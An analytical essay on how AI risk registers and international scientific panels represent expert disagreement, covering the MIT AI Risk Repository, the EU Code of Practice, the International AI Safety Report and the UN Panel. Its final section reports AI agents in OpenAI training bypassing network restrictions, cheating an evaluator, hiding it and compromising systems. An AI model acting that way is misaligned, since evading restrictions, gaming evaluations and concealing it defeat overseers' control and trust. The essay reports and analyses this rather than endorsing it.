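# How Risk Registers Should Represent Expert Disagreement About Severity and Likelihood

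## What is a risk register, and what do AI experts disagree about?

A risk register is a maintained list of possible harms, usually with a judgement of how likely each one is and how severe it would be. Governments, companies and research groups use registers to decide which risks to act on first, who is responsible and how much to spend. The format suits harms that people can count, such as floods or stolen laptops, better than it suits harms from artificial intelligence (AI). AI experts disagree widely about both likelihood and severity, most of all for catastrophic outcomes. A register normally has space for only one entry for likelihood and one for severity, so somebody has to decide what to enter.

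The fields in a risk register are fairly standard. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology sets out a template with twelve of them in its guidance *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025). They include a description of the risk, its likelihood, its impact, an "exposure rating" that combines the two, a planned response with its cost, and an owner responsible for the risk. No field records how far the assessors disagreed. Assumptions and reasoning go into a separate "risk detail record", which keeps the register short. That is sensible for a company with hundreds of cyber risks, but a director who reads only the register can't tell whether the assessors disagreed about a rating, or why.

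The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is a useful public model. It is the external version of the government's security risk assessment and covers 95 risks and linked scenarios for emergency planners, businesses and charities. The government classes the evolving impact of AI as a "chronic" risk, a slow and continuous problem like climate change, and assesses chronic risks by a separate method. The science department also has a dedicated AI register. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) confirmed that this register includes scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. AI companies publish much less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers twelve developers' published safety policies, none of which gives probability or severity scores for the risks it identifies.

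### What an entry needs before anyone can compare it

Likelihood is the probability that a stated harm occurs within a stated period, called the time horizon. Severity is how bad the harm would be if it occurred, on a stated scale such as deaths, money, or damage to rights and institutions. A scenario ties both to a particular course of events. Quinn and colleagues give the example of construction work that severs an unprotected fibre-optic cable, cuts off a data centre and takes down a company's financial systems. This scenario includes a cause, a weakness, an asset and a result. "Loss of control of AI" alone is a topic rather than a scenario, so two experts who both give it a 5% likelihood may be thinking of quite different events.

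A flood and an attack can sit in the same row of the chart without being equally likely over the same period. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives the likelihood of floods and other non-malicious events over five years, but the likelihood of attacks over two, because malicious threats change faster. An attack with a 12% chance over two years belongs in the guide's 5–25% band. If the yearly chance stays constant, the chance of the attack within five years is 1 − 0.88^2.5, or about 27%, which would put it in the top band.

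Differing harm thresholds make estimates even harder to compare. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts how likely each of 24 risks was to cause an outcome as bad as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years. The average estimate was above 5% for every risk. In earlier forecasting tournaments, one of which set the threshold at 800 million deaths, estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Some of that gap may be real disagreement, but nobody can tell how much, because a disaster that costs $100 billion and kills nobody meets the first threshold but not the 800-million-death one.

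### Uncertainty in one expert, disagreement between several

Suppose two panels of ten experts estimate the likelihood of the same scenario, with the same horizon and threshold. In panel A, all ten say 10%. In panel B, five say 0% and five say 20%. The mean is 10% in both panels.

The experts in panel A are uncertain, and they agree about how uncertain to be. New evidence might move all of them, but there is no dispute among them for it to settle. In panel B half the experts think the harm will not happen and half see a one-in-five chance. Presumably each camp believes something about the world that the other does not, and somebody could go and look. (It is kinder to read "0%" here as "too small to bother with". Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, a probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever turns up.)

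This affects what the owner of a register should buy. Suppose the harm would cost $100 million and a $5 million safeguard would prevent it. At 10% the expected loss is $10 million, so the safeguard is worth its price in either panel. But in panel B, if the camps are equally likely to be right, there is an even chance that the safeguard is a waste. A study that showed which camp was right would save $5 million half the time, so the owner could justify paying up to $2.5 million for one before buying the safeguard. A reader who sees only "10%" has no reason to commission one.

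Panel B is realistic. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together a concerned group, who gave an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 a 20% probability, and a sceptical group, who gave it 0.12%. The midpoint is almost exactly 10%.

Vague wording can also blur the distinction between shared uncertainty and disagreement. On loss of control of AI, the House of Lords Library, a research service of the UK Parliament, writes that "it is uncertain how likely or impactful this risk may be". That sentence would be true if every expert were unsure, or if half were alarmed and half dismissed the risk.

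Risk scientists also distinguish between kinds of uncertainty in a single expert's estimate. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, separate stochastic uncertainty, the randomness that more knowledge cannot reduce, from epistemic uncertainty, which it can. An expert who is unsure of a number can give a range, such as 25% to 50%, and judge how strong the knowledge behind it is. Both are worth including in a register, but someone still has to compare different experts' ranges to find out whether they agree.

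### Where the disagreements come from

Some disagreements are about definitions. Suppose a hiring tool selects women at 75% of the rate at which it selects men. A rule of thumb from employment law treats anything below 80% as unfair, so an auditor who follows it records a harm, while an auditor who draws the line at 70% records none, even though they agree on every fact about the tool. Wilson and colleagues point out that the 80% line rests on precedent and tradition, and that no current evidence shows it to be a better measure of unfairness than 70% or 90%. More testing won't resolve this disagreement, so the auditors need to agree on a threshold or the register needs to give both.

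Other experts share a definition but read the evidence differently, and an event such as an accepted mathematical proof can settle their disagreement. One such dispute was about the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million prize. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of these problems by 2040, and another quarter gave 30%.

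Most of the argument over catastrophic AI seems to be about causes or forecasts. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to split what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI into separate premises, then looked for the points where optimists and pessimists contradict each other. On existential risk, about two-thirds of the root disagreements (those that do not depend on another disagreement) concerned causes or forecasts, while about 19% concerned present facts and 11% concerned values.

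*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports estimates of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe from two of the podcast guests: effectively zero from the AI researcher Yann LeCun and 99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and about whether many well-behaved AI systems could make one system's failure recoverable. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and the language models had to infer many premises that speakers left unstated, so the percentages are rough. Still, Koçak and colleagues note that months of structured argument between opposing experts led to the same diagnosis.

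Values matter more in the debate about AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion-chatbot company Replika, argues that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman does not dispute her measurements, but he prefers real human company and doubts that comfort from an artificial partner is the right thing to measure. Another loneliness study would not settle their disagreement. Koçak and colleagues also found that only about a quarter of the opposing pairs of arguments in this debate directly contradicted each other, compared with 82% in the existential risk debate, which suggests that the two sides are often talking about different things. Giving AI companionship a severity score means taking a side in this disagreement.

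The probability in a risk register can also depend heavily on whom the compiler asks. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to an adapted version of the question from an audience at Harvard University, whose mean before the event was 50.5%. The two results are only roughly comparable, because the audience had chosen to come, the wording had changed slightly, and AI had advanced for more than two years in between.

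Professional groups differ too. Field asked 111 AI experts to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Only about one in ten of the people he contacted replied, and at most ten or so were safety researchers, so the direction of the gap is more believable than its size. Field also found that 63% of respondents knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. He takes this as a sign that many sceptics have not encountered the arguments. Another possible explanation is that people who found the arguments convincing went on to study them.

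### Why catastrophic outcomes split experts most

A base rate is the frequency with which something has happened in comparable past cases. Someone estimating next year's losses from online fraud can start from last year's and adjust, and two analysts who start from the same count rarely reach estimates that differ by a factor of 100. Nobody has a count of AI-caused catastrophes, so experts fall back on their general picture of how technology and institutions behave, and those pictures differ enormously. The two groups that Rosenberg and colleagues studied gave estimates that differed by a factor of about 170. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) takes methods from nuclear and aerospace engineering and concludes that, for events with little or no history, assessors should aim for broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, rather than precise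 probabilities.

The compiler of a risk register also can't simply trust whichever group has the better record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares domain experts with "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate prediction, on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups did about equally well overall. Even if one had clearly done better, that would have been only weak evidence about which group is right about 2100.

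The UK register limits the problem for ordinary emergencies by having planners work from a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of a risk after excluding highly unlikely extremes. For a pandemic, that currently means up to half the population falling ill. Experts disagree about which extreme AI outcomes are highly unlikely, so a compiler would have to settle that dispute before choosing a scenario for AI.

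A harm can be both catastrophic and near-term, since "catastrophic" describes how bad it is and "near-term" describes how soon it comes. Cybercrime is happening now, and a large enough attack on banks or power grids could pass the $100 billion mark within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers harms ranging from financial losses from cybercrime to a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, all in one round of questions. Critics of the focus on existential risk argue that it diverts attention from imminent harms such as misinformation and lost jobs. They may be right, but that is a claim about how people respond to lists of risks, and it needs its own evidence.

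### Two meanings of "calibrated"

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as they predict, so that events they call 10% likely happen about one time in ten. Saeri and colleagues use "calibrated" in this sense when they warn that their figures summarise expert belief and are not "calibrated real-world frequencies". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses "calibrated language" differently, to mean a fixed vocabulary in which terms such as "likely" and "low confidence" have published definitions. "Confidence language" is a less confusing name for this vocabulary, because an author can follow it correctly and still be badly calibrated if the things they call likely seldom happen. Nobody can directly check calibration for AI catastrophes, since that takes many forecasts with known outcomes.

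### The formats on offer

The compiler of a register has roughly six ways to handle a split like the one in panel B. The simplest is to list the risk without giving it a weight. The compiler can also describe the dispute, either in ordinary prose or in confidence language, which uses defined terms. A fourth option is pooling, which combines the experts' probabilities into one figure by a stated rule, such as the mean or the median. A fifth is to report the opposing groups side by side, each with its own estimate. The last is to place the risk in one cell of a matrix, a grid of likelihood bands against severity bands, and rank it by that cell.

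## What does a list of risks without weights tell its reader?

A list without weights names possible harms but doesn't judge how likely or severe they are. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland maintain a large and careful example, a public database called the MIT AI Risk Repository. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes how they built it. The current version, published in the journal *Patterns* in 2026, contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents, none with a probability or severity score.

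The team collected existing lists of AI risks. In April 2024 they searched academic databases for frameworks that classify AI risks across several industries and places. Together with citation searches and suggestions from experts, this produced 17,288 records. They screened 7,945 of these, using software that learns from reviewers' choices which records to show next, then read 91 in full and kept 43. Recommendations added 31 more documents by December 2025. The team copied every category and subcategory of risk from each document, keeping the original wording and noting the page.

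They then sorted the entries in two ways. One scheme covers causes: whether a human or an AI system brings the harm about, whether on purpose, and whether before or after the system is in use. The other covers the type of harm, in seven domains:

- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
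- AI system safety, failures and limitations

These divide into 24 subdomains, such as "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation". About 13% of the entries have no subdomain because they lacked detail or did not describe a risk. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the database links each risk to its source, with supporting quotes and page numbers. Readers can therefore check any entry they doubt, which most registers do not allow.

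Slattery and colleagues say that they gave up some precision for breadth and "could not capture" likelihood, severity or interactions between risks. Their sources would not have helped much, since only twelve of the 74 documents define "risk", and those definitions differ. Several combine the probability of a harm with its severity, while another uses "the impact of uncertainty on objectives". Thirty-two documents don't explain their methods in any detail. One expert who reviewed the sorting scheme suggested recording severity and probability because policymakers would want them, but the team left that for future work.

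### The case for leaving weights out

A number that nobody can support is worse than a blank, because readers will use it. If the team had given each of the 1,725 entries a likelihood, they would have had to invent most of the figures or copy them from sources that measure different things. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that failure to measure an AI risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low. A blank field is consistent with this warning, unlike a "low" entered for lack of evidence.

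A list without weights also prevents any group of experts from removing a risk by scoring it near zero. Only 3% of the documents mention the welfare of AI systems, and 7% mention "multi-agent risks", which arise when AI systems interact with each other. A compiler who dropped every risk mentioned in fewer than 10% of the documents would delete only these two. Both may turn out to matter a great deal, and new concerns nearly always start with a few people.

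Even without weights, a long list is also useful because it helps readers avoid overlooking whole categories of risk. The typical document in the collection covers 8 of the 24 subdomains and none covers all of them, so someone who relies on a single framework will probably miss most subdomains. When MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, announced the first release, project lead Peter Slattery worried that decision-makers would rely on incomplete overviews and develop "collective blind spots".

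Leaving out weights is a poor way to handle disagreement. An unweighted entry would look the same for panel A, whose experts agree on 10%, for panel B, which is split between 0% and 20%, and for a panel that unanimously put the chance of harm at one in a million. The reader learns that somebody considered the risk worth naming, but has to find out elsewhere whether anybody disputes it.

### How weights come back anyway

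If a list doesn't weight its risks, a reader with limited time still has to decide which ones to look at first, and the list's layout can unintentionally influence that decision.

Subdivision is probably the least obvious way this happens. Slattery and colleagues suggest that organisations use the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews, and use the scheme to inform how they allocate resources. Suppose a company divides a $2.4 million safety budget equally among the subdomains, at $100,000 each. Discrimination and toxicity has three subdomains and gets $300,000. Cyberattacks, biological weapons, nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons share one subdomain, so together they get $100,000. An early draft of the scheme listed lethal autonomous weapons separately. Had the team kept that as a 25th subdomain, the same rule would give weapons and cyberattacks $192,000, nearly doubling their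 share even though nobody had learned anything new about weapons.

No real company would budget so mechanically, but a team makes the same equal split, less visibly, whenever it gives each heading one slide, one meeting or one member of staff.

The order of entries can mislead in a similar way, because a reader who starts at the top and runs out of time will miss the later ones. The MIT team started from a taxonomy of language-model risks that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2022, which had six areas and began with discrimination and hate speech. Many entries about AI safety and system failure did not fit, so the team added a seventh domain at the end. That is why "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" comes nineteenth out of 24. The team does not present the order as a ranking. Fraud comes after cyberattacks in the paper and before them on the project's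 website, which suggests that nobody attached much importance to the order.

Counts are more tempting because they look like data. Slattery and colleagues report both how many entries fall into each subdomain and how many documents mention it. A few of their figures show how differently the two counts can rank the same risks:

| Subdomain | Share of all entries | Share of documents that mention it |
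|---|---|---|
| Exposure to toxic content | 8% | 33% |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 6% | 63% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 5% | 60% |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 5% | 26% |
| Multi-agent risks | 3% | 7% |
| Competitive dynamics (AI "races") | 1% | 21% |

Toxic content has more entries than weapons, but nearly twice as many documents mention weapons. Multi-agent risks have about three times as many entries as competitive dynamics but appear in a third as many documents. These counts diverge because some source documents subdivide their topics more than others. A document that splits one topic into ten subcategories contributes ten entries, while one that covers the same topic in a paragraph may contribute one. For the same reason, "1,725 risks" does not mean 1,725 different harms. Around 75 of the entries concern loss of privacy alone.

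### Why a count of mentions measures neither likelihood nor severity

Counting documents instead of entries removes the distortion from subdivision, but a mention still shows only that an author thought a topic belonged in a framework. The author may have included it because the harm is common, terrible, or easy to study, or because the previous framework had it. An author who considers a harm remote and one who considers it imminent each add one to the count. To estimate likelihood, a reader would need to know how probable each author thought the harm was over a stated period, and most of the documents don't include this information.

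The documents are also not independent of each other. Their most common method is a review of existing literature, so a risk can pass from one framework to the next without anybody finding new evidence for it. The collection includes both the 2021 and 2022 versions of Google DeepMind's taxonomy, which each cover 13 of the 24 subdomains, almost all of them the same. Both versions count, although two documents that draw on the same source provide little more evidence than one.

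The team's selection rules also affect the counts. They excluded documents in languages other than English and documents about a single category of risk. That is reasonable for a project about broad frameworks, but it means that a thousand specialist papers on algorithmic discrimination or biological weapons would not change the counts. The team has also not yet tested whether outsiders would sort new risks into the same subdomains, so some of the smaller differences between counts may reflect how one person read an ambiguous phrase.

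Some evidence suggests that the risks documents mention most often are not always the ones experts judge most severe. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* summarises a later Delphi study of the same 24 subdomains. Experts in that study put competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities among the five most severe risks, though only about a fifth and a quarter of the documents, respectively, mention them. Discrimination and privacy did not make the top five, though well over half of the documents mention them. Document counts and expert ratings measure different things, but they can agree, as they did in placing weapons and cyberattacks high. Expert ratings also have problems.

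Slattery and colleagues are sometimes careful about this. They note that most entries concern harms after deployment, and say that the right distribution would depend on evidence about frequency and severity that their review did not cover. Elsewhere they suggest that regulators could use technical standards to address the 42% of risks that come from AI systems' actions. That figure is a share of entries, but a regulator could easily mistake it for a share of the harm.

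### When a place on the list has consequences

The MIT team can add an entry while creating almost no work for anyone, but adding one to the list of systemic risks in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice creates work for the companies that build the most capable models. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) explains that the Code is a voluntary tool, which independent experts prepared to help developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly meaning models powerful enough to cause harm on a very large scale, so a firm that makes a small hiring tool can ignore that chapter.

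The final July 2025 version of the Code names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's behaviour and opinions. A developer that signs the Code has to treat all four as systemic risks, whatever its own view of them, and also has to look for others. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) describes this search as a structured process in which the developer considers evidence about possible risks and compiles its own list. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) mentions public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and the well-being of society as broad starting points.

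According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, a developer that has listed a risk has to write scenarios for it, estimate its likelihood and severity, decide whether it is acceptable, reduce it if not, and repeat the process. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories will often need to use at least state-of-the-art methods for this, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule the risk out.

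Suppose a developer thinks that loss of control is almost impossible but that its model could worsen discrimination across a continent. It still has to build scenarios and run tests for loss of control. For discrimination, it has to go through the identification process, but if it concludes that the risk is not systemic, the safety chapter requires nothing further, though other laws may still apply.

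Listing risks without weights is a fairly sensible way to handle disagreement about catastrophic risks, at least at the first stage, because people can agree that a risk deserves investigation without agreeing on its probability. Someone who gives a $100 billion disaster only a 0.1% chance still expects a loss of $100 million, and might well accept spending a few million dollars on tests that could help prevent it. The trouble comes at the next stage, because the Code avoids putting a number on the dispute by leaving each developer to estimate likelihood and severity for itself.

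The choice of four risks also involved judgements that the list does not record. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, notes that early drafts also included infringement of fundamental rights. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, warned in *EU AI Act*, its response to the first draft, that effort on the listed categories would leave risks with better recent evidence "under-resourced". That was a prediction, but the company was right to treat the list as a set of priorities. The way risks are subdivided also matters here, since weapons and cyberattacks share one of MIT's 24 subdomains but are two of the Code's four named risks.

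Governments can also give a risk less weight by deleting it. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) now carries a notice that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. A reader who finds no mention of misinformation in the revised framework will not be able to tell whether experts judged the risk small or an official told NIST to remove it.

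### Somebody still has to triage

In its original framework, NIST warns that trying to eliminate all risk can be counterproductive, because some failures will happen anyway and unrealistic expectations waste scarce resources. It advises organisations to give the most urgent attention and the most thorough management to the risks they judge highest in a particular setting. As a rough guide to where to begin, it suggests that a system that deals directly with people, or that learned from sensitive personal data, may deserve higher initial priority than one that exchanges non-sensitive data with other machines.

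These cues work reasonably well for privacy but could mislead on catastrophic risks. Some experts would put an AI agent that runs experiments on a company's own computers near the top of their list, even though it might never interact with customers or handle medical records. NIST does say that organisations should regularly reassess even low-priority systems, since they can have downstream effects.

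A manager can't tell from an unweighted list whether the framework's strictest rule applies. NIST advises stopping development and deployment where serious harm is imminent, where severe harm is already occurring, or where "catastrophic risks are present", until people can manage the risk sufficiently. In panel B, the experts would split evenly on whether a catastrophic risk is present. NIST does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate, so a manager with only a list of 24 headings would have to decide whose judgement to act on without knowing that the experts disagreed.

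## How do the international scientific panels on AI report disagreement?

Two international bodies describe AI risks mainly in prose, which gives them room to explain that experts disagree and why. One produces the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established in August 2025. Neither publishes a risk register, but someone compiling one could easily copy their descriptions into it.

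The Safety Report and the UN Panel share some people, so agreement between them doesn't amount to two independent opinions. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel. At least two other Panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report.

### The Safety Report's rule on disagreement

The Safety Report had a written rule on disagreement before its first edition came out. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) includes principles that authors should state clearly where experts agree and acknowledge "where and why there is disagreement in the wider expert community". The government repeated the rule in *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a notice it updated while the second edition was in preparation. An author can follow this rule without revealing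 how many experts are on each side or how far apart their estimates are.

A separate procedure deals with disagreement inside the project. Governments and international organisations nominate an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. If its members can't agree, the Chair decides what to write, and anyone who still objects can ask for a footnote or an appendix. This is an easy way to show readers exactly which claims an adviser disputed. The government wrote the procedure for the first edition. In the 2026 edition, the sections on loss of control and labour markets have no dissenting footnotes, which could mean that every adviser accepted the text or that those who objected didn't pursue it.

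### Loss of control: reasons without numbers

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They write that expert opinion on its likelihood "varies greatly". Some experts think outcomes as bad as human extinction are plausible, while others think they are implausible because they expect that AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

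Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to three conditions for loss of control. AI systems would need the capability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that capability harmfully, and a setting that gives them the access and opportunity to do so. This breakdown is more useful than it may look. Suppose three experts estimate each condition in turn, assuming that the earlier ones hold:

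| | Capability | Harmful tendency | Opportunity | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 90% | 50% | 40% | 18% |
| Expert 2 | 2% | 50% | 40% | 0.4% |
| Expert 3 | 90% | 50% | 1% | 0.45% |

Experts 2 and 3 have almost the same estimate in the last column, but for different reasons. Expert 2 doubts that AI will become capable enough, while Expert 3 expects people to restrict and monitor it well enough. If a new AI system clearly had the capabilities, Expert 2 might raise their estimate to 18%, while Expert 3 would barely change theirs. A register that recorded only the last column would hide this difference. Prose that gives reasons can preserve it, though Bengio and colleagues don't say how many sceptics resemble each expert.

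Their summary of the dispute is less helpful because it contrasts two views that are compatible. One camp considers loss of control "implausible", while the other considers it likely enough, given its severity, to merit attention. Even a very small chance of a large enough disaster can justify preparing for it, so some of the apparent disagreement may exist only because one camp is judging how likely the outcome is and the other is judging whether it deserves attention.

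### Labour markets: more evidence and a hidden "if"

Bengio and colleagues have more evidence on jobs, because researchers can measure employment. They cite national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no relationship between AI and overall employment. They also cite studies of narrower groups, which found both declines and increases. Four months after the release of ChatGPT, writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Another study found that demand for freelance machine-learning programming rose by 24%. In AI-exposed occupations in the United States, employment fell among younger workers but held steady or rose among older ones.

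These results are compatible, since junior writers can lose work while the national total stays flat. A compiler who summarised them as "experts disagree about the effect on jobs" would be reporting a dispute that doesn't exist. A careful reader can avoid that mistake because Bengio and colleagues say which workers each study covered.

Some economists predict that AI will have little effect on total employment. Others argue that if AI outperforms people at nearly all tasks, wages and employment could fall substantially. An economist in the first group could accept that conditional claim but doubt that AI will become that capable. Bengio and colleagues attribute many of the disagreements to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all valuable work more cheaply than people.

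Neither section uses a defined confidence scale like the IPCC's, and the report's introduction doesn't set one out. When Bengio and colleagues write that AI will "likely" automate a wide range of cognitive tasks, the reader has to guess whether they mean 60% or 95%. They worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on forecasts of AI capabilities, so they aren't opposed to numbers, but such forecasts would help with only the first column of the table above.

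### What "emerging risks" leaves out

The 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They argue that their analysis is most valuable where the science is least developed, and that a narrower report complements other work, including the UN Panel's.

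This division of labour seems reasonable. The 2026 edition's "emerging" risks still include scams, cyberattacks, job losses and AI companions, not just catastrophes. But a compiler who relied on it alone would have an entry for loss of control and none for a hiring tool that discriminates against women. The UN Panel is left to cover the risks that the Safety Report dropped.

### The UN Panel's "broad consensus"

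The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which has 40 members from many disciplines, published its preliminary report in July. The panel describes its mandate as documenting "scientific evidence, consensus and disagreements". Its report covers much of what the Safety Report left out, including privacy, discrimination, children's rights and energy use.

The Panel explains in a disclaimer that the report represents "a broad consensus" and that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" (presumably they meant "unanimous"). The Panel thus acknowledges some disagreement, but readers can't find out which points were in dispute, and "broad consensus" could mean 39 members or 25.

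The Panel reports disagreement well on economics and poorly on loss of control. In its overview of AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little supervision, it writes that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as agents gain agency, and that current oversight can't adequately manage this risk. The passage gives no probability and no opposing view, so someone who read only that wouldn't know that some experts think the worst outcomes are implausible.

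On economics, the Panel makes the size of the disagreement clear. It says that forecasts differ by roughly a factor of ten and gives examples. A conservative forecast has AI adding less than 1% to productivity over ten years, while intermediate forecasts have it raising economic output by 5% to 7% over the same period. In one scenario of full automation, output grows roughly tenfold and real wages fall sharply. The Panel also cites a large survey of economists and other experts with a median of about 1.2% a year by 2030. However, it describes that figure as AI's contribution to productivity growth in the text and simply as productivity growth in a footnote, so readers can't safely compare it with the conservative forecast.

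The same footnote casts doubt on the Safety Report's explanation of why economists disagree. The Panel notes that most of the survey's disagreement about the economy remained even when experts assumed the same progress in AI. Yet at the launch, Bengio told reporters that economists typically reach different conclusions because they have different expectations of how AI will develop (United Nations, *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*).

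Both explanations could be right over different periods, since the survey's headline figure is for 2030 and the Safety Report's "eventually" has no date. But an explanation of why experts disagree needs evidence, because it affects which research could help resolve the dispute. Better capability forecasts would help if economists disagree about AI progress, but the money should go to studies of firms and workers if they disagree about how labour markets absorb AI.

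### The criticism from Umeå

A week after the launch, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published a critique, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They argue that the Panel had a mandate to document disagreement and instead presented "a smoothed broad consensus". Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, so she is not hostile to the idea.

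They are right about loss of control, though the economics section is a partial exception. They ask the Panel to publish its threshold for consensus and explain how it handles minority positions. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), an earlier proposal for the Panel, suggested that an advisory council approve the final report by consensus if possible and by a two-thirds majority if not. Even a published vote count would be more informative than "broad consensus".

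Tucker and colleagues also object that the Panel emphasizes advanced AI and catastrophic risk, and covers the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause in much less depth. They note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some prominent members. They don't question anyone's integrity, but unless the Panel explains how it chose and ranked its topics, a reader can't tell whether a risk is prominent because of the evidence or because of who was on the Panel.

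The complaint about emphasis seems overstated. The executive summary's discussion of risks begins with AI-generated child abuse material, deaths linked to chatbots, and disinformation, and turns to catastrophic outcomes in the next paragraph. But the complaint about method is fair, because the Panel says it focuses on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks without explaining how it picked them.

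Finally, Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to use calibrated confidence language to show how strong the evidence is for each position. This would help readers interpret a phrase like "grows significantly", which could rest on laboratory tests, real incidents or theoretical argument. But the Panel would also need to print the competing positions, because adding "high confidence" to a sentence that left out the sceptics would mislead readers more than the same sentence without a confidence label.

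### What the Panel can say in its defence

Lack of time is the best excuse for how the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* handles disagreement. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the Panel, told reporters at the launch that the members had never worked together before their appointment in February and wrote the report in about a month and a half. A group of 40 people in that position will probably settle for wording they can all accept. The report is explicitly preliminary, and according to its web page, the Panel plans further consultations and briefs. Its next annual report is due to inform a UN meeting in May 2027.

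Ressa also defended the consensus itself, calling the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" and "the minimum we all agree on". A minimum is useful to a government that wants to know what it can safely assume. But suppose the 40 members' estimates for some harm ranged from 0.1% to 40%. The only minimum they could all sign would be 0.1%, so the reader would learn the least worried member's estimate but not how high the others went. Ressa's description is also hard to reconcile with the Panel's disclaimer that members might not endorse every point, which would be unnecessary if everyone agreed on everything in the report.

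Lack of time doesn't explain everything. At the same briefing, Bengio took only a few sentences to explain that some researchers think AI progress has reached a plateau, others expect the exponential trend to continue, and many fear an acceleration as AI takes over AI research. He said he saw no evidence for a plateau, but that decision-makers should prepare for all three scenarios. The Panel could have put a similar paragraph beside its warning about loss of control.

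### The September brief

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first thematic brief in September 2026 as an "advance unedited version". The brief is the nearest thing to a response, whether or not the Panel meant it as one. It examines an incident that the Panel summarises on its page *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Between May and July, without a human directing the individual steps, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests bypassed network restrictions, cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems.

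This time the Panel was more careful about uncertainty. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the brief neither predicts severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable, which is the right way to treat a missing estimate. The Panel also states in the release that its findings are not subject to UN review or approval, which answers a question about government interference that Tucker and colleagues had raised in July.

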